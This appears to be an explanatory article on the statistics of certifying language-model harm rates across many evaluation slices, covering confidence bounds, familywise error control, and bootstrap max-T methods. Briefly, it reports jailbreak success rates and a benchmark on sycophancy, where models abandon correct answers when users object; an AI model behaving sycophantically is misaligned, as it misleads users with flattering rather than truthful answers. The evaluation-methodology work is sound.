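# Simultaneous bootstrap bounds on harm rates across many safety-evaluation slices

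## What does it mean to certify a harm rate in every category?

In a safety evaluation of a language model, testers send the model a set of prompts, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The score is the share of answers marked harmful. Developers and government institutes usually report separate scores by kind of harm, language and style of prompt, because a model may refuse all help with violent crime and still write convincing fraud letters, or refuse in English and comply in Swahili. Readers who see forty low scores tend to conclude that the model is acceptable in all forty categories. Determining whether the data support that conclusion is a statistical problem, and it is harder for all forty categories together than for any one of them.

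Suppose an evaluation covers 12 harm categories in 5 languages. Testers write 100 prompts for each pairing of category and language, called a cell, and collect one answer to each prompt, for 6,000 answers in all. They want to report on each cell, each category across languages, each language across categories, and the whole evaluation.

| Kind of slice | Number of slices | Prompts in each |
|---|---|---|
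| One category in one language | 60 | 100 |
| One category, all languages | 12 | 500 |
| One language, all categories | 5 | 1,200 |
| Everything | 1 | 6,000 |

That makes 78 slices, where a slice is any defined subset of the prompts. The collection is the full set of slices for which the testers claim a guarantee. The slices overlap, so a fraud prompt in Swahili counts towards its own cell, the fraud total, the Swahili total and the grand total.

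Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere ran a similar exercise, testing two models in ten languages on five harm categories (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Three categories had 100 prompts each, privacy had 148, and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) had 251. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative, partly because they come from a single run per language.

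### The rate behind the score

Suppose the model gives 3 harmful answers to the 100 fraud prompts in Swahili. The observed harm rate in this sample is 3%, but a certificate is about how often the model would answer harmfully if testers kept drawing prompts of the same kind forever. Statisticians call the observed rate an estimate and the long-run rate the estimand.

The second number does not exist until somebody has fixed several things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set them out for jailbreaking in what they call a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts. The success criterion *s* is a rule that assigns 1 to an undesirable answer and 0 to any other. The goal distribution *D* is a probability distribution over harmful requests. The conditions *C* cover the constraints, resources and information under which the attack takes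 place. Their scheme includes the unaltered prompt as a special case, so it also fits an evaluation without any attack. For a slice with its own distribution *D*, the harm rate is then

p = P(s(answer, prompt) = 1), with the prompt drawn from *D* and the answer produced under *C*.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a harm rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, so it is not a property of the model alone. Changing any of the other four can change the harm rate p even if the model stays the same.

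The distribution of prompts is the easiest part to overlook. Vij and colleagues mix requests that target a risk with benign ones that resemble ordinary use, and a larger benign share would lower the harm rate of any category. The prompts in a category may also fit its label poorly. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected ten prompts that an earlier jailbreaking study had filed under prohibited political activities. Answering one would clearly have broken the developer's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. The measured harm rate on such a slice, whether low or high, is weak evidence about political misuse.

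Sampling conditions matter just as much. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model's answers to the same prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

The way testers count can matter more than either. Suppose each answer to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful. If testers sample 392 answers and count the prompt as a failure when any of them is harmful, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one attack had 392 tries per prompt and its rival had one. They also ran 160 prompts from another study through Llama 2 7B Chat. That study had reported a 31% attack success rate with one answer per prompt. With 50 answers per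 prompt at a high temperature, the rate was 83%. The two studies used different judges, but most of the gap plausibly comes from the 50 attempts.

Even careful disclosures can leave the unit unclear. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported 4 flagged cases among 328 prompts. Testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card gives only the number of flagged prompts. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what a user experiences.

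The evaluation has two sources of chance, the draw of the prompt and the draw of the answer. Nazeri and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and study only the second. The 12-by-5 evaluation involves both, and the harm rate of a slice is the average, over prompts, of each prompt's probability of a harmful answer. A rate of 1% could mean that every prompt gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, or that 1% of prompts get one every time. We can't distinguish these cases using independently drawn prompts with a single answer to each, but they are very different for an attacker who can retry.

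Two sources of error in the observed rate as an estimate of p will remain even with more data of the same kind. The judge is a proxy for the criterion *s*, and the prompts on file are a proxy for *D*. A confidence bound accounts only for random sampling error.

### From an observed rate to a certificate

Testers first choose a threshold τ, the harm rate below which a slice counts as acceptable. They then need an upper confidence bound, a limit which the true rate will exceed only with small probability. Let n be the number of independent prompts in the slice and x the number of harmful answers. The standard exact bound, due to Clopper and Pearson, is the rate u that solves

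P(Binomial(n, u) ≤ x) = α,

where α is the error probability the testers accept, usually 5%. In words, u is the rate at which a result as good as the one observed, or better, would have had only a 5% chance. With no harmful answers the equation becomes (1 − u)ⁿ = α, and u = 1 − α^(1/n). Nazeri and colleagues want a lower limit as well, so they allot α/2 to each side. A certificate needs only the upper side and can use the whole of α there. For a clean sheet on 520 prompts, Kaur gives a one-sided 95% bound of 0.57%.

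The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh prompts, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. It does not mean that this model's harm rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%. Calculating that chance would also require a prior probability distribution for the harm rate.

Testers can reach the same decision with a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, which they keep unless there is enough evidence against it, is that the slice is unsafe, meaning p ≥ τ. The p-value is the probability of x or fewer harmful answers if the rate were exactly τ. If it falls below α, testers reject the null hypothesis and issue a certificate, a statement that the slice's harm rate is below τ. The test and the bound always agree because u is below τ exactly when the p-value is below α.

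With 520 harmless answers and a threshold of 1%, the p-value is 0.99⁵²⁰, or about 0.5%, so the slice is certified. With a threshold of 0.1%, the p-value is 59%, which is too high to certify the slice. Someone who certified every slice with no harmful answers, whatever the p-value, would pass a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% in 59% of evaluations, which Kaur reports as the false-certification probability.

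Because the null hypothesis is that the slice is unsafe, a false positive here is a false certificate: a certificate for a slice whose true rate is at or above the threshold. That is the reverse of a medical screening test, where a false positive is a false alarm. The opposite error is to withhold a certificate from a slice that deserves one. It costs time and money, but nobody has then made a false claim of safety, and a slice without a certificate may be perfectly safe. (Readers who turn to Kaur should know that the labels there run the other way, with H₀ standing for acceptable risk.)

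Drug regulators have put the burden of proof in the same place. In December 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on the cardiovascular risk of new diabetes drugs. Makers had to show that the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, new drug against control, was below 1.8. Finding no significant increase in risk was not enough, because a small trial will often find none. In 2020 the agency proposed replacing that guidance.

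### Many slices, one error rate

A 5% test falsely certifies a given unsafe slice at most 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one false certificate grows with the number of unsafe slices tested. If 100 independent slices each have a true harm rate exactly at the threshold, and each is tested at 5%, the probability of at least one false certificate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The average number of false certificates per evaluation is five.

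This is a worst case, because a slice well above the threshold is less likely to be falsely certified than one exactly at it, and a slice below the threshold cannot be falsely certified at all. If only 10 of the 100 slices sat at the threshold and the rest were safe, the figure would be 40%. Tests on counts also tend to be somewhat stricter than their nominal 5%, because harmful answers come in whole numbers. But testers do not know in advance how many of their slices are unsafe, so they cannot assume a lower figure applies. The FDA uses the term multiplicity for the general problem, in which making many comparisons in one trial without adjustment can raise the rate of false conclusions above what the investigators intended.

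The usual quantity to control is the familywise error rate, which John Tukey introduced in 1953. It is P(V ≥ 1), the probability of issuing at least one false certificate, where V is the number of false certificates across all slices. Control has to hold for every possible mixture of safe and unsafe slices, which statisticians call strong control. Weak control covers only the case where every null hypothesis is true, meaning all 78 slices are unsafe. A weak guarantee would be little use to a developer who expects most slices to be safe but worries about two or three.

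Simultaneous upper bounds can provide the same guarantee. These are limits U₁, …, U₇₈, one per slice, that all hold together with probability at least 1 − α. Testers can certify every slice whose bound is below τ. A certificate is false only if the slice has p ≥ τ > U, which means its bound has failed, and the probability that any bound fails is at most α. This argument holds for every τ at once, so testers can choose the threshold after seeing the bounds, or use a stricter one for bioweapons than for plagiarism.

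AI evaluation has used these ideas mostly to compare models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) covers methods for comparing 3 to 20 models, prompts or agents at a time and scores their intervals by familywise coverage, the share of simulated evaluations in which every interval contains its true difference. Holding one model to a threshold in 78 slices is a different task from ranking twenty models, but the same error rate applies to both.

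The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of m slices at level α/m. For the 78 slices, that level is 0.05/78, or about 0.064%, instead of 5%. The correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. At most m slices are unsafe, and each adds at most α/m to that sum, so the total is at most α. The slices don't need to be independent, and they can overlap in any way. The testers may also divide α unevenly, for example by giving the grand total a larger share than the cells, provided they decide the shares before they see the data.

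Certifying every category at once requires a stricter test for each. If a slice produces no harmful answers, getting the same bound takes about two and a half times as many prompts when it is one of 78 slices as when it is tested alone. When slices are independent, the correction is only slightly stricter than necessary. If 100 independent slices all have harm rates at the threshold and each is tested at exactly 0.05%, the familywise error rate is 4.9%, just under the 5% target. If the 100 slices were identical, one test would decide them all, so the familywise error rate would be 0.05% and the correction would be a hundred times too strict.

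The 78 slices fall somewhere between these two cases. A lucky run of harmless answers to fraud prompts in Swahili lowers four observed rates at once. Results are also correlated when several models answer the same questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* identifies resampling methods, including Westfall and Young's, as the ones that exploit such correlation. Their max-T correction takes its critical value from the resampled distribution of the largest test statistic across all slices, so the size of the correction depends on how strongly the slices are correlated in the data.

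### Drawing the sample again

Resampling here means the bootstrap, which Efron (1979) introduced in *Bootstrap Methods* to estimate how much a statistic would vary from sample to sample when only one sample is available. The method draws n new observations with replacement from the original n, each with probability 1/n, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The statistic is recomputed for each of many such draws, and its spread approximates its real sampling error. Cochran, in *Bradley Efron*, relays an illustration that uses a survey of 100 household incomes. Someone writes each income on a slip of paper and puts the slips in a hat. They then draw a slip, note the income and put the slip back, 100 times in all. The average of the noted incomes is one bootstrap average, and the spread of 250 such averages shows how far the original average can be trusted.

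Efron gives data made up of zeros and ones as the simplest possible example, and harm data are exactly that. Number ten prompts from 1 to 10, with 1 to 5 in French and 6 to 10 in Korean, and let the answers to prompts 3 and 7 be harmful. The observed rate is 20% in each language and 20% overall. One draw with replacement might give prompts

3, 8, 1, 3, 10, 5, 6, 9, 2, 7.

Prompt 3 appears twice and prompt 4 has dropped out. The French rate in this resample is 2 out of 5, the Korean rate is still 1 out of 5, and the overall rate has risen to 3 out of 10. Over very many resamples, the overall rate is zero in 11% of them, 10% in another 27%, 20% in 30%, 30% in 20%, and higher in the remaining 12%. A single rate doesn't require resampling, because the textbook formula √(0.2 × 0.8/10) gives its standard deviation, about 13 percentage points. Resampling becomes useful with several rates at once,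 because each resample reproduces the overlap between slices without needing a formula for it. Here, the second copy of prompt 3 raised both the French rate and the overall rate.

The bootstrap also has a weakness when harms are rare, because a sample then normally contains no harmful answers. If all ten answers in the example had been harmless, every resample would have been harmless too, and the bootstrap would have shown no uncertainty about the harm rate.

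Drawing slips one at a time imitates independent sampling. Observations are independent when knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others, and they are identically distributed when they all come from the same distribution. Ten requests drawn at random from a large pool satisfy both conditions, at least approximately. Ten prompts made by paraphrasing two requests five ways each are not independent, because a model that complies with one wording of a request will probably comply with another.

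Exchangeability is a weaker condition. Observations are exchangeable when reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but dependent draws can be too. When slips are drawn from the hat without replacement, each draw changes the odds for the next, yet every order of the slips is equally likely. Or suppose a provider secretly tosses a coin to choose which of two model versions answers a whole evaluation. Early answers then carry information about later ones, since they are evidence of which version is responding, but the order of the answers still makes no difference.

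If French and Korean answers are exchangeable whenever the two languages are equally safe, testers can shuffle the language labels many times and count how often a shuffle produces a gap at least as large as the real one. This gives a test of equality with an exact error rate. The test cannot show that either language's harm rate is below 1%, since two equally dangerous languages would pass it just as well. Results from a red-teamer, a tester who attacks the model to find its failures, are often not even exchangeable. Red-teamers usually learn from earlier answers as they write new prompts, so harmful answers tend to bunch towards the end of the session.

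## Which claims need a correction for many slices?

A developer that evaluates 78 slices can make three kinds of claim. It can make a blanket claim that every slice has a harm rate below 1%. It can publish a pass list, naming the slices that passed without claiming anything about the rest. Or it can publish a table of limits, with a separate upper bound on the harm rate of each slice. Simultaneous upper bounds support all three, but the blanket claim needs no correction if every slice passes an ordinary 5% test.

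A low overall rate supports none of the three claims. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), an analysis of how to audit AI systems, works out how large an unsafe slice can be before it pushes the overall rate over the threshold τ. If the slice makes up a share m of the prompts and has harm rate p₁, and the remaining prompts have rate p₀, the overall rate stays below τ whenever m < (τ − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀). In the 12-by-5 evaluation, each cell holds one sixtieth of the prompts. If 59 cells had a harm rate of 0.1%, the last one could have a rate of 54% and the overall rate would still be below 1%.

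### The blanket claim and the worst slice

Berger (1980; journal version 1982), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considered a buyer of upholstery fabric. An industry standard listed nine requirements, including breaking strength, colourfastness and flammability, and the fabric was acceptable only if it met all of them. Berger's rule tests each requirement at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. The risk of accepting a fabric that does not meet the standard is then at most 5%. Statisticians call this method an intersection-union test.

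The proof for slices is short. Suppose the blanket claim is false, so that at least one slice has a harm rate at or above τ. Pick one such slice and call it j. The testers make the claim only if all slices pass, and j is one of them, so

P(all slices pass) ≤ P(slice j passes) ≤ α.

The argument holds for any number of slices, however they overlap, because the true harm rates determine j before anyone draws a sample. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) states this condition explicitly when it applies the same reasoning to rules for when a model should answer. If we picked j after drawing the sample, say as the unsafe slice with the best score, its chance of passing could be well above 5%.

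The same argument gives a bound on the worst slice. Testers calculate an uncorrected 95% upper bound for each slice and take the largest, M. The bound for the slice with the highest true harm rate is at or above that rate with probability at least 95%, and M is at least as large as that bound. So M is a valid 95% upper bound on the highest harm rate in the collection. If the uncorrected bounds run from 0.6% to 2.4%, the testers can say with 95% confidence that no slice's true rate exceeds 2.4%, but they can't say with the same confidence that every slice's rate is within its own bound.

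The blanket test is often stricter than its nominal 5%. If two independent slices are exactly at the threshold, both pass only 0.25% of the time, an example *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) uses to show how conservative the method can be. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) therefore allows a looser level for each test. The FDA rejects this for drugs that must succeed on two outcomes, even if the level rises only from 5% to 6% or 7%.

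Berger's second theorem supports the agency. It shows that the risk of a false claim approaches the full 5% when one requirement just fails and all the others are met by a wide margin. For a language model, that means one category is at the threshold and harmful answers almost never occur in the other 77. A model with a single weak spot like this is plausible, and testing each slice at 7% would produce a false blanket claim about it almost 7% of the time.

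### Why pass lists and tables are different

A blanket claim that all slices are safe is made falsely only if every unsafe slice passes its test, while a list of passing slices is wrong if any unsafe slice passes. Berger explained the difference in a guest post, *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple"* (Berger and Senn, 2014), after commenters had called the method that requires every test to pass by the opposite method's name. When one success out of several is enough for a claim, each test needs a level below α.

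A simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compared four equally good models. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19.2% of 2,000 repetitions. The rate would have been 26.5% if the tests had been independent, but each model took part in three of them. With the Bonferroni correction, the simulated rate fell to 4.2%.

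A table of upper bounds can be wrong in more ways than a pass list, because a safe slice's bound can fall below its true harm rate, whereas only unsafe slices can be false entries on a pass list.

The correction can make the upper bound much higher for small slices. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) studies predictions that guide clinical decisions. It certifies subgroups of patients under a multiplicity correction and withholds the certificate from any subgroup that fails. For one subgroup with no errors in 42 cases, the corrected upper bound on the error rate was 21.6%, whereas an uncorrected 95% bound would be 6.9%.

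Some statisticians object to any correction when each hypothesis is judged on its own. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) correctly argues that running more tests raises the chance of at least one false positive, but not the chance of a false positive in any given test. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a separate guarantee for each group of inputs without a Bonferroni correction, because it doesn't promise that all the guarantees hold at once. A company that will use a model only for Swahili customer service, and chose that slice in advance, can rely on an uncorrected test of it.

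The 5% error rate applies to a slice before anyone knows its result, but readers of a pass list see only the slices that passed. If every slice's true harm rate were exactly at the threshold, every certificate on an uncorrected list would be false.

For the same reason, testers can't make a blanket claim valid by removing the slices that failed. If they test 78 categories, drop one that failed, and report on "all 77 categories", the report is a list of the categories that passed and needs the correction for all 78.

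### The price of leaving out the correction

The blanket claim needs no correction, but every slice must pass in the same evaluation. Suppose the threshold τ is 1% and a slice passes only if it produces no harmful answers to 299 prompts, the smallest sample for which zero harmful answers meets the 5% level. A slice with a true harm rate of 0.1% passes with probability 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%. If 100 such slices are independent, the probability that they all pass is about 10⁻¹³, so the developer would almost never be able to make the blanket claim, even though every slice's true harm rate is a tenth of the threshold.

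More prompts don't help if the testers still insist on a clean sheet. With 1,049 prompts, a slice with a rate of 0.1% has no harmful answers only 35% of the time. The larger sample has to come with an allowance for some failures, which the exact test permits without any loss of its 5% guarantee:

| Prompts per slice | Harmful answers allowed | One slice at 0.1% passes | 100 independent slices all pass |
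|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 0.02% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 7% |
| 773 | 3 | 99.2% | 45% |
| 913 | 4 | 99.75% | 78% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 99.92% | 93% |

With about three and a half times as many prompts, a good model will usually pass a test that it would otherwise almost certainly fail. Positive correlation between slices would also help. If all 100 slices passed or failed together, a good model would pass even the 299-prompt test 74% of the time.

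The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. The FDA notes that a trial with an 80% chance of success on each of two independent outcomes has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both, and it advises against requiring more than two unless they are clinically very important. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends that, when every test must succeed, planners of experiments comparing versions of a product adjust the chance of missing a real success but not the significance level. To keep the total risk of a miss at 20% across 100 slices, testers can allow each slice a 0.2% risk. The row with 1,049 prompts meets that target, and the row with 913 falls just short.

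With a Bonferroni correction, each of 100 slices must pass at the 0.05% level, which at 773 prompts per slice again requires no harmful responses. If every slice has a harm rate of 0.1%, each has a 46% chance of passing, so the testers can expect to certify about 46. Without the correction, they have a 45% chance of certifying all 100 and a 55% chance of certifying none. The average number certified is nearly the same, but with the correction the testers almost always certify at least one slice.

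Berger uses a theorem of Lehmann's to show that, under certain conditions, the all-must-pass rule is the most powerful test among those in which better data can never turn a pass into a failure. For normally distributed data, *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) constructs an intersection-union test that is more powerful than the usual likelihood ratio test and has the same error rate. That result doesn't apply directly here because counts of zero to five harmful answers are far from normally distributed.

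### Certifying safe slices and flagging unsafe ones

Testers may also want to report the slices that look dangerous. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) control the false discovery rate when they flag groups. This rate is the expected proportion of flags that are false, with the proportion counted as zero when there are no flags. When they certify groups, they control the familywise error rate, using bootstrap methods that also bound each group's performance. They use different standards because they consider a false flag less damaging than a false certificate. In a safety evaluation, a false flag usually leads to more testing, which tends to expose the mistake, while a false certificate may end the testing.

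Flagging a slice also uses the opposite null hypothesis from certifying it. Testers must reject the hypothesis that the slice's harm rate is at or below τ. A slice with little data will often get neither a flag nor a certificate.

Cherian and Candès applied their flagging method to COMPAS, software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people from the news organisation ProPublica. According to the journal version of their paper, they audited 48 groups formed from race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were rated high-risk, was more than 5 percentage points above the average, and they set the false discovery rate at 10%. They flagged nearly every subgroup under 25 and found that the disparity among African-American defendants came mainly from the younger ones.

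The method uses the bootstrap to calculate a p-value for each group, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one at or below its rank times α/m, and flags that group and all those before it. With 48 groups and a false discovery rate α of 10%, the limit is 0.2% for the smallest p-value, 2.1% for the tenth and 10% for the last. A Bonferroni correction would apply the 0.2% limit to all 48.

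Cherian and Candès prove that the procedure works in large samples when each outcome is either 0 or 1, as a harm label is, and the comparison value is known in advance, as τ would be. The proof also requires the outcomes in each group to have some minimum variance, and rare harms come close to violating this requirement. The COMPAS audit falls outside the theorem because its comparison value, the average false positive rate, was estimated from the same data. In simulated audits of income predictions, repeated 1,000 times at each sample size, false flags averaged at most 4.5% against a limit of 10%, including in tasks that broke the theorem's assumptions.

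Flagging can also continue as new hypotheses arise. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses the SAFFRON procedure, which tests hypotheses one after another, allocates part of an error budget to each, and adjusts its rejection threshold as results come in.

### A limit on the share of false certificates

Controlling the false discovery rate, the looser standard, is a problem for certification even when a developer has hundreds of slices, because the rate is an average over repeated evaluations. When slices are strongly correlated, a 10% rate could mean no false certificates in nine evaluations and only false certificates in the tenth.

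False discovery exceedance control deals with this by limiting the proportion of false certificates in the evaluation at hand. Testers choose a tolerated proportion γ and an error probability α, and the procedure keeps the proportion at or below γ with probability at least 1 − α. Setting γ to zero gives familywise control. Setting α to 50% keeps the median proportion at or below γ, which is about as loose as false discovery rate control, which limits the mean.

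*Resampling-based multi-resolution false discovery exceedance control* (Hemerik, 2026) extends the max-T method to this standard and lets users narrow their attention to the strongest results after seeing the data. In Hemerik's example, γ is 5% and the procedure rejects 42 hypotheses. If each rejection is treated as a certificate, at most two of the 42 certificates are false, at most one of the 39 with the strongest evidence is false, and none of the top 19 is false. These statements all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α.

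The procedure improves on max-T only when it issues many certificates. If it rejects fewer than 1/γ hypotheses, here 20, max-T rejects exactly the same ones, because a single error among 19 rejections would already exceed 5%. The exact finite-sample guarantee also requires transformations of the data, such as shuffles, that leave the relevant distribution unchanged. Shuffling labels can't test a harm threshold, so testers would have to use the bootstrap version, whose guarantee holds only as samples grow large.

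### Who decides what belongs to the family?

Each of these standards applies to a family of tests, and somebody has to decide which tests belong to it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on that decision in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. They audited a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to give up a correct answer when the user objects. In one experiment, they moved an instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question. One model then gave in 19 percentage points more often, and another gave in 7.8 points less often. The difference between the two models had a p-value of 0.0059.

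Gupta and colleagues corrected this result with Holm's method, which controls the familywise error rate and is never stricter than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest of m p-values with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. They tried three families:

| Family | Tests | Limit for this result | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hypotheses | 6 | 0.0167 | Yes |
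| The instruction experiment | 13 | 0.0042 | No |
| Every comparison in the paper | 41 | 0.0021 | No |

They adopted the family of six because they think a correction should cover separate claims and shouldn't penalise a study for repeating a test or adding a control. They describe this as the only verdict that depends on the grouping, but their tables contain another. One model's response to the timing of the objection (p = 0.0162) is significant among the six tests but not among the 41. The reasoning for the small family is sensible, though someone who wanted a p-value of 0.0059 to stay significant could argue the same way. They print all three groupings, so readers who disagree with the choice can use a different one.

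Other studies of language models have made similar choices. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) discloses that its family of eight comparisons was chosen after the results were available. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) ran 2,496 tests and corrected them in 16 separate blocks of 156. Holm's method reduced the number of significant results from 1,798 to 1,400. The chance of any false positive is at most 5% within each block, but it could reach 56% across all 16 if the blocks are independent. A developer who corrects separately within each of five languages has a milder form of the same problem. The 5% limit holds for a reader interested only in Korean, but the chance of a false certificate somewhere in the report could be up to 25%.

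The FDA has drug makers group a trial's outcomes into families and rank them before the trial. Primary outcomes determine whether the trial has met its objective, secondary outcomes can support further claims, and exploratory outcomes need no correction because they generally support no conclusions. Safety testers could rank slices the same way. Whatever the ranking, the family for a pass list has to include every slice that could have appeared on it, so a developer who tests 78 slices and lists 60 must correct for all 78.

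The strongest reason for familywise control is that some errors are much more severe than others. Knowing that at most 5% of the entries are wrong is little reassurance to a reader who looks up the entry for biological weapons. Exceedance control weights all errors equally, so the two false certificates among 42 could concern plagiarism or nerve agents. The errors also aren't random, because they can occur only in slices that are unsafe.

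The case for weaker control gets stronger as the number of slices grows. Crossing categories with languages and prompt styles soon produces thousands of slices, and under familywise control most of the safe ones would go uncertified unless the samples were very large. Readers couldn't tell those safe slices from the dangerous ones. If a team uses the certificates only to decide where to test next, a few wrong certificates are acceptable in exchange for certifying more slices.

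A developer can treat slices differently. Suppose 5 of the 78 slices concern mass-casualty weapons. With an equal Bonferroni split, a slice needs 732 prompts with no harmful responses to be certified at τ = 1%. If the five severe slices share 4 of the 5 percentage points of error and the other 73 share the remaining point, the requirement falls to 481 prompts for a severe slice and rises to 886 for the rest. The familywise guarantee stays at 5%. The developer could instead put the severe slices under familywise control and the others under exceedance control, and state the two guarantees separately. Either way, the testers have to make the division before they see any results. Otherwise, they might give a severe category a larger share because it narrowly missed certification.

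## How does the Westfall–Young method work?

A Bonferroni correction assumes the worst pattern of overlap between slices, so it works for any pattern. Westfall and Young (1993), in *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing*, showed how to estimate the actual pattern by resampling the data. Harm labels are binary, and the book has a chapter on binary data. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls their max-T correction by far the most popular resampling method for controlling the familywise error rate.

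Testers issue a false certificate when an unsafe slice looks so much safer in the sample than it is that it passes. If the largest such error is too small to make an unsafe slice pass, they issue no false certificates. So they only need to know how large the largest error tends to be, not how every possible combination of errors behaves.

### One resample for all slices

For slice k, let p̂ₖ be the observed harm rate, nₖ the number of prompts and seₖ = √(p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/nₖ) the standard error. The test statistic is

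Tₖ = (τ − p̂ₖ)/seₖ,

the number of standard errors by which the observed rate lies below the threshold. Suppose the model gives 12 harmful answers to the 1,200 Swahili prompts and τ is 2%. The observed rate is 1%, the standard error is 0.29 percentage points, and T is 3.48.

To find out how large T must be for a certificate, testers take these steps:

1. Draw a new sample of prompts with replacement, keeping each prompt's verdict attached. If the design fixed 100 prompts per cell, draw 100 within each cell.
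2. From this one resample, recompute the rate p̂*ₖ and the standard error se*ₖ of every slice, and calculate T*ₖ = (p̂ₖ − p̂*ₖ)/se*ₖ.
3. Record the largest T*ₖ across all slices.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The critical value c is the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima.

They then certify every slice with Tₖ > c. This is the single-step version of max-T.

The resampled statistic T*ₖ has p̂ₖ where the original has τ. The resamples are drawn from the observed data, so the observed rate is their true rate, and T*ₖ measures only sampling error. If a resample contains 15 harmful answers to Swahili prompts, T* is −0.78. If it contains 8, T* is +1.42, because the resample has a lower harm rate than the observed data. Sampling error in this direction leads to false certificates, so testers record the largest T*ₖ in each resample.

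The rates for all slices must be computed from the same resample, so that a lucky draw of Swahili fraud prompts lowers the rate in every slice that includes them, as it would in a real sample. Resampling each slice separately would destroy this correlation between the rates. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (Dezeure, Bühlmann and Zhang, 2016) describes a similar failure in regression. When the size of the random errors varies between observations, one common resampling method still gives valid intervals for single coefficients, but it gets the correlations between coefficients wrong, so its simultaneous intervals are not valid.

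Dividing by the standard error puts large and small slices on the same scale. Timans, Straehle and colleagues point out in *Max-Rank* (2025) that max-T requires comparable statistics. Without the division, slices with 100 prompts would produce nearly all the maxima, because their rates vary most, and the margin would be far too wide for a slice with 1,200 prompts.

Dividing by the standard error also causes problems when harms are rare. A slice with no harmful answers has a standard error of zero, which leaves T undefined. Even a slice with 3 harmful answers among 100 will have none in about 5% of resamples, which makes T* infinite. The plain formula suits slices with a fair number of harmful answers, but small slices need a different scaling or an exact bound.

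### Upper bounds from the same maxima

The critical value also gives an upper bound for each slice. Let pₖ be the true harm rate and

Zₖ = (pₖ − p̂ₖ)/seₖ.

Nobody can calculate Zₖ, because pₖ is unknown, but the resampled T*ₖ imitate it. If they imitate it well, the largest Zₖ is at most c with probability of about 95%. Whenever that happens, every slice satisfies

pₖ ≤ p̂ₖ + c × seₖ = Uₖ.

These are simultaneous upper bounds. If c is 3, the bound for Swahili is 1% plus three times 0.29 percentage points, or about 1.9%. Rearranging the formula shows that Uₖ is below τ exactly when Tₖ is above c, so the bounds and the test certify the same slices. The chance of any false certificate is therefore at most about 5%.

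Dezeure and colleagues build two-sided intervals the same way, using the resampled maximum for one end and the resampled minimum for the other, and splitting the error probability equally between them. A certificate needs only the upper end, so the full 5% error probability can go there.

Dezeure and colleagues also note that max-T needs fewer resamples than a bootstrap-based Bonferroni correction. For 78 slices, the Bonferroni correction would need the cutoff for the most extreme 0.064% of each slice's resampled distribution, or about one resample in 1,560, which testers couldn't estimate from 1,000 resamples. Max-T needs only the 95th percentile of a single distribution, and 50 of 1,000 resamples lie beyond that.

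### Removing slices that have passed

The single-step critical value c accounts for possible errors in all 78 slices, including those with overwhelming evidence of safety. In the step-down version, testers certify every slice with Tₖ > c, remove those slices, and recompute the maxima over the rest from the same resamples. The new critical value can't be higher than the old one, so more slices may pass. Testers repeat this until a round certifies no new slices.

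An exercise in Hemerik is small enough to work through by hand. It has three hypotheses, here called slices A, B and C, an error rate of 20%, and five data sets, one of which is the real data.

| | Real data | Resample 1 | Resample 2 | Resample 3 | Resample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice A | 6.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Slice B | 6.3 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Slice C | 3.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
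| Largest | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

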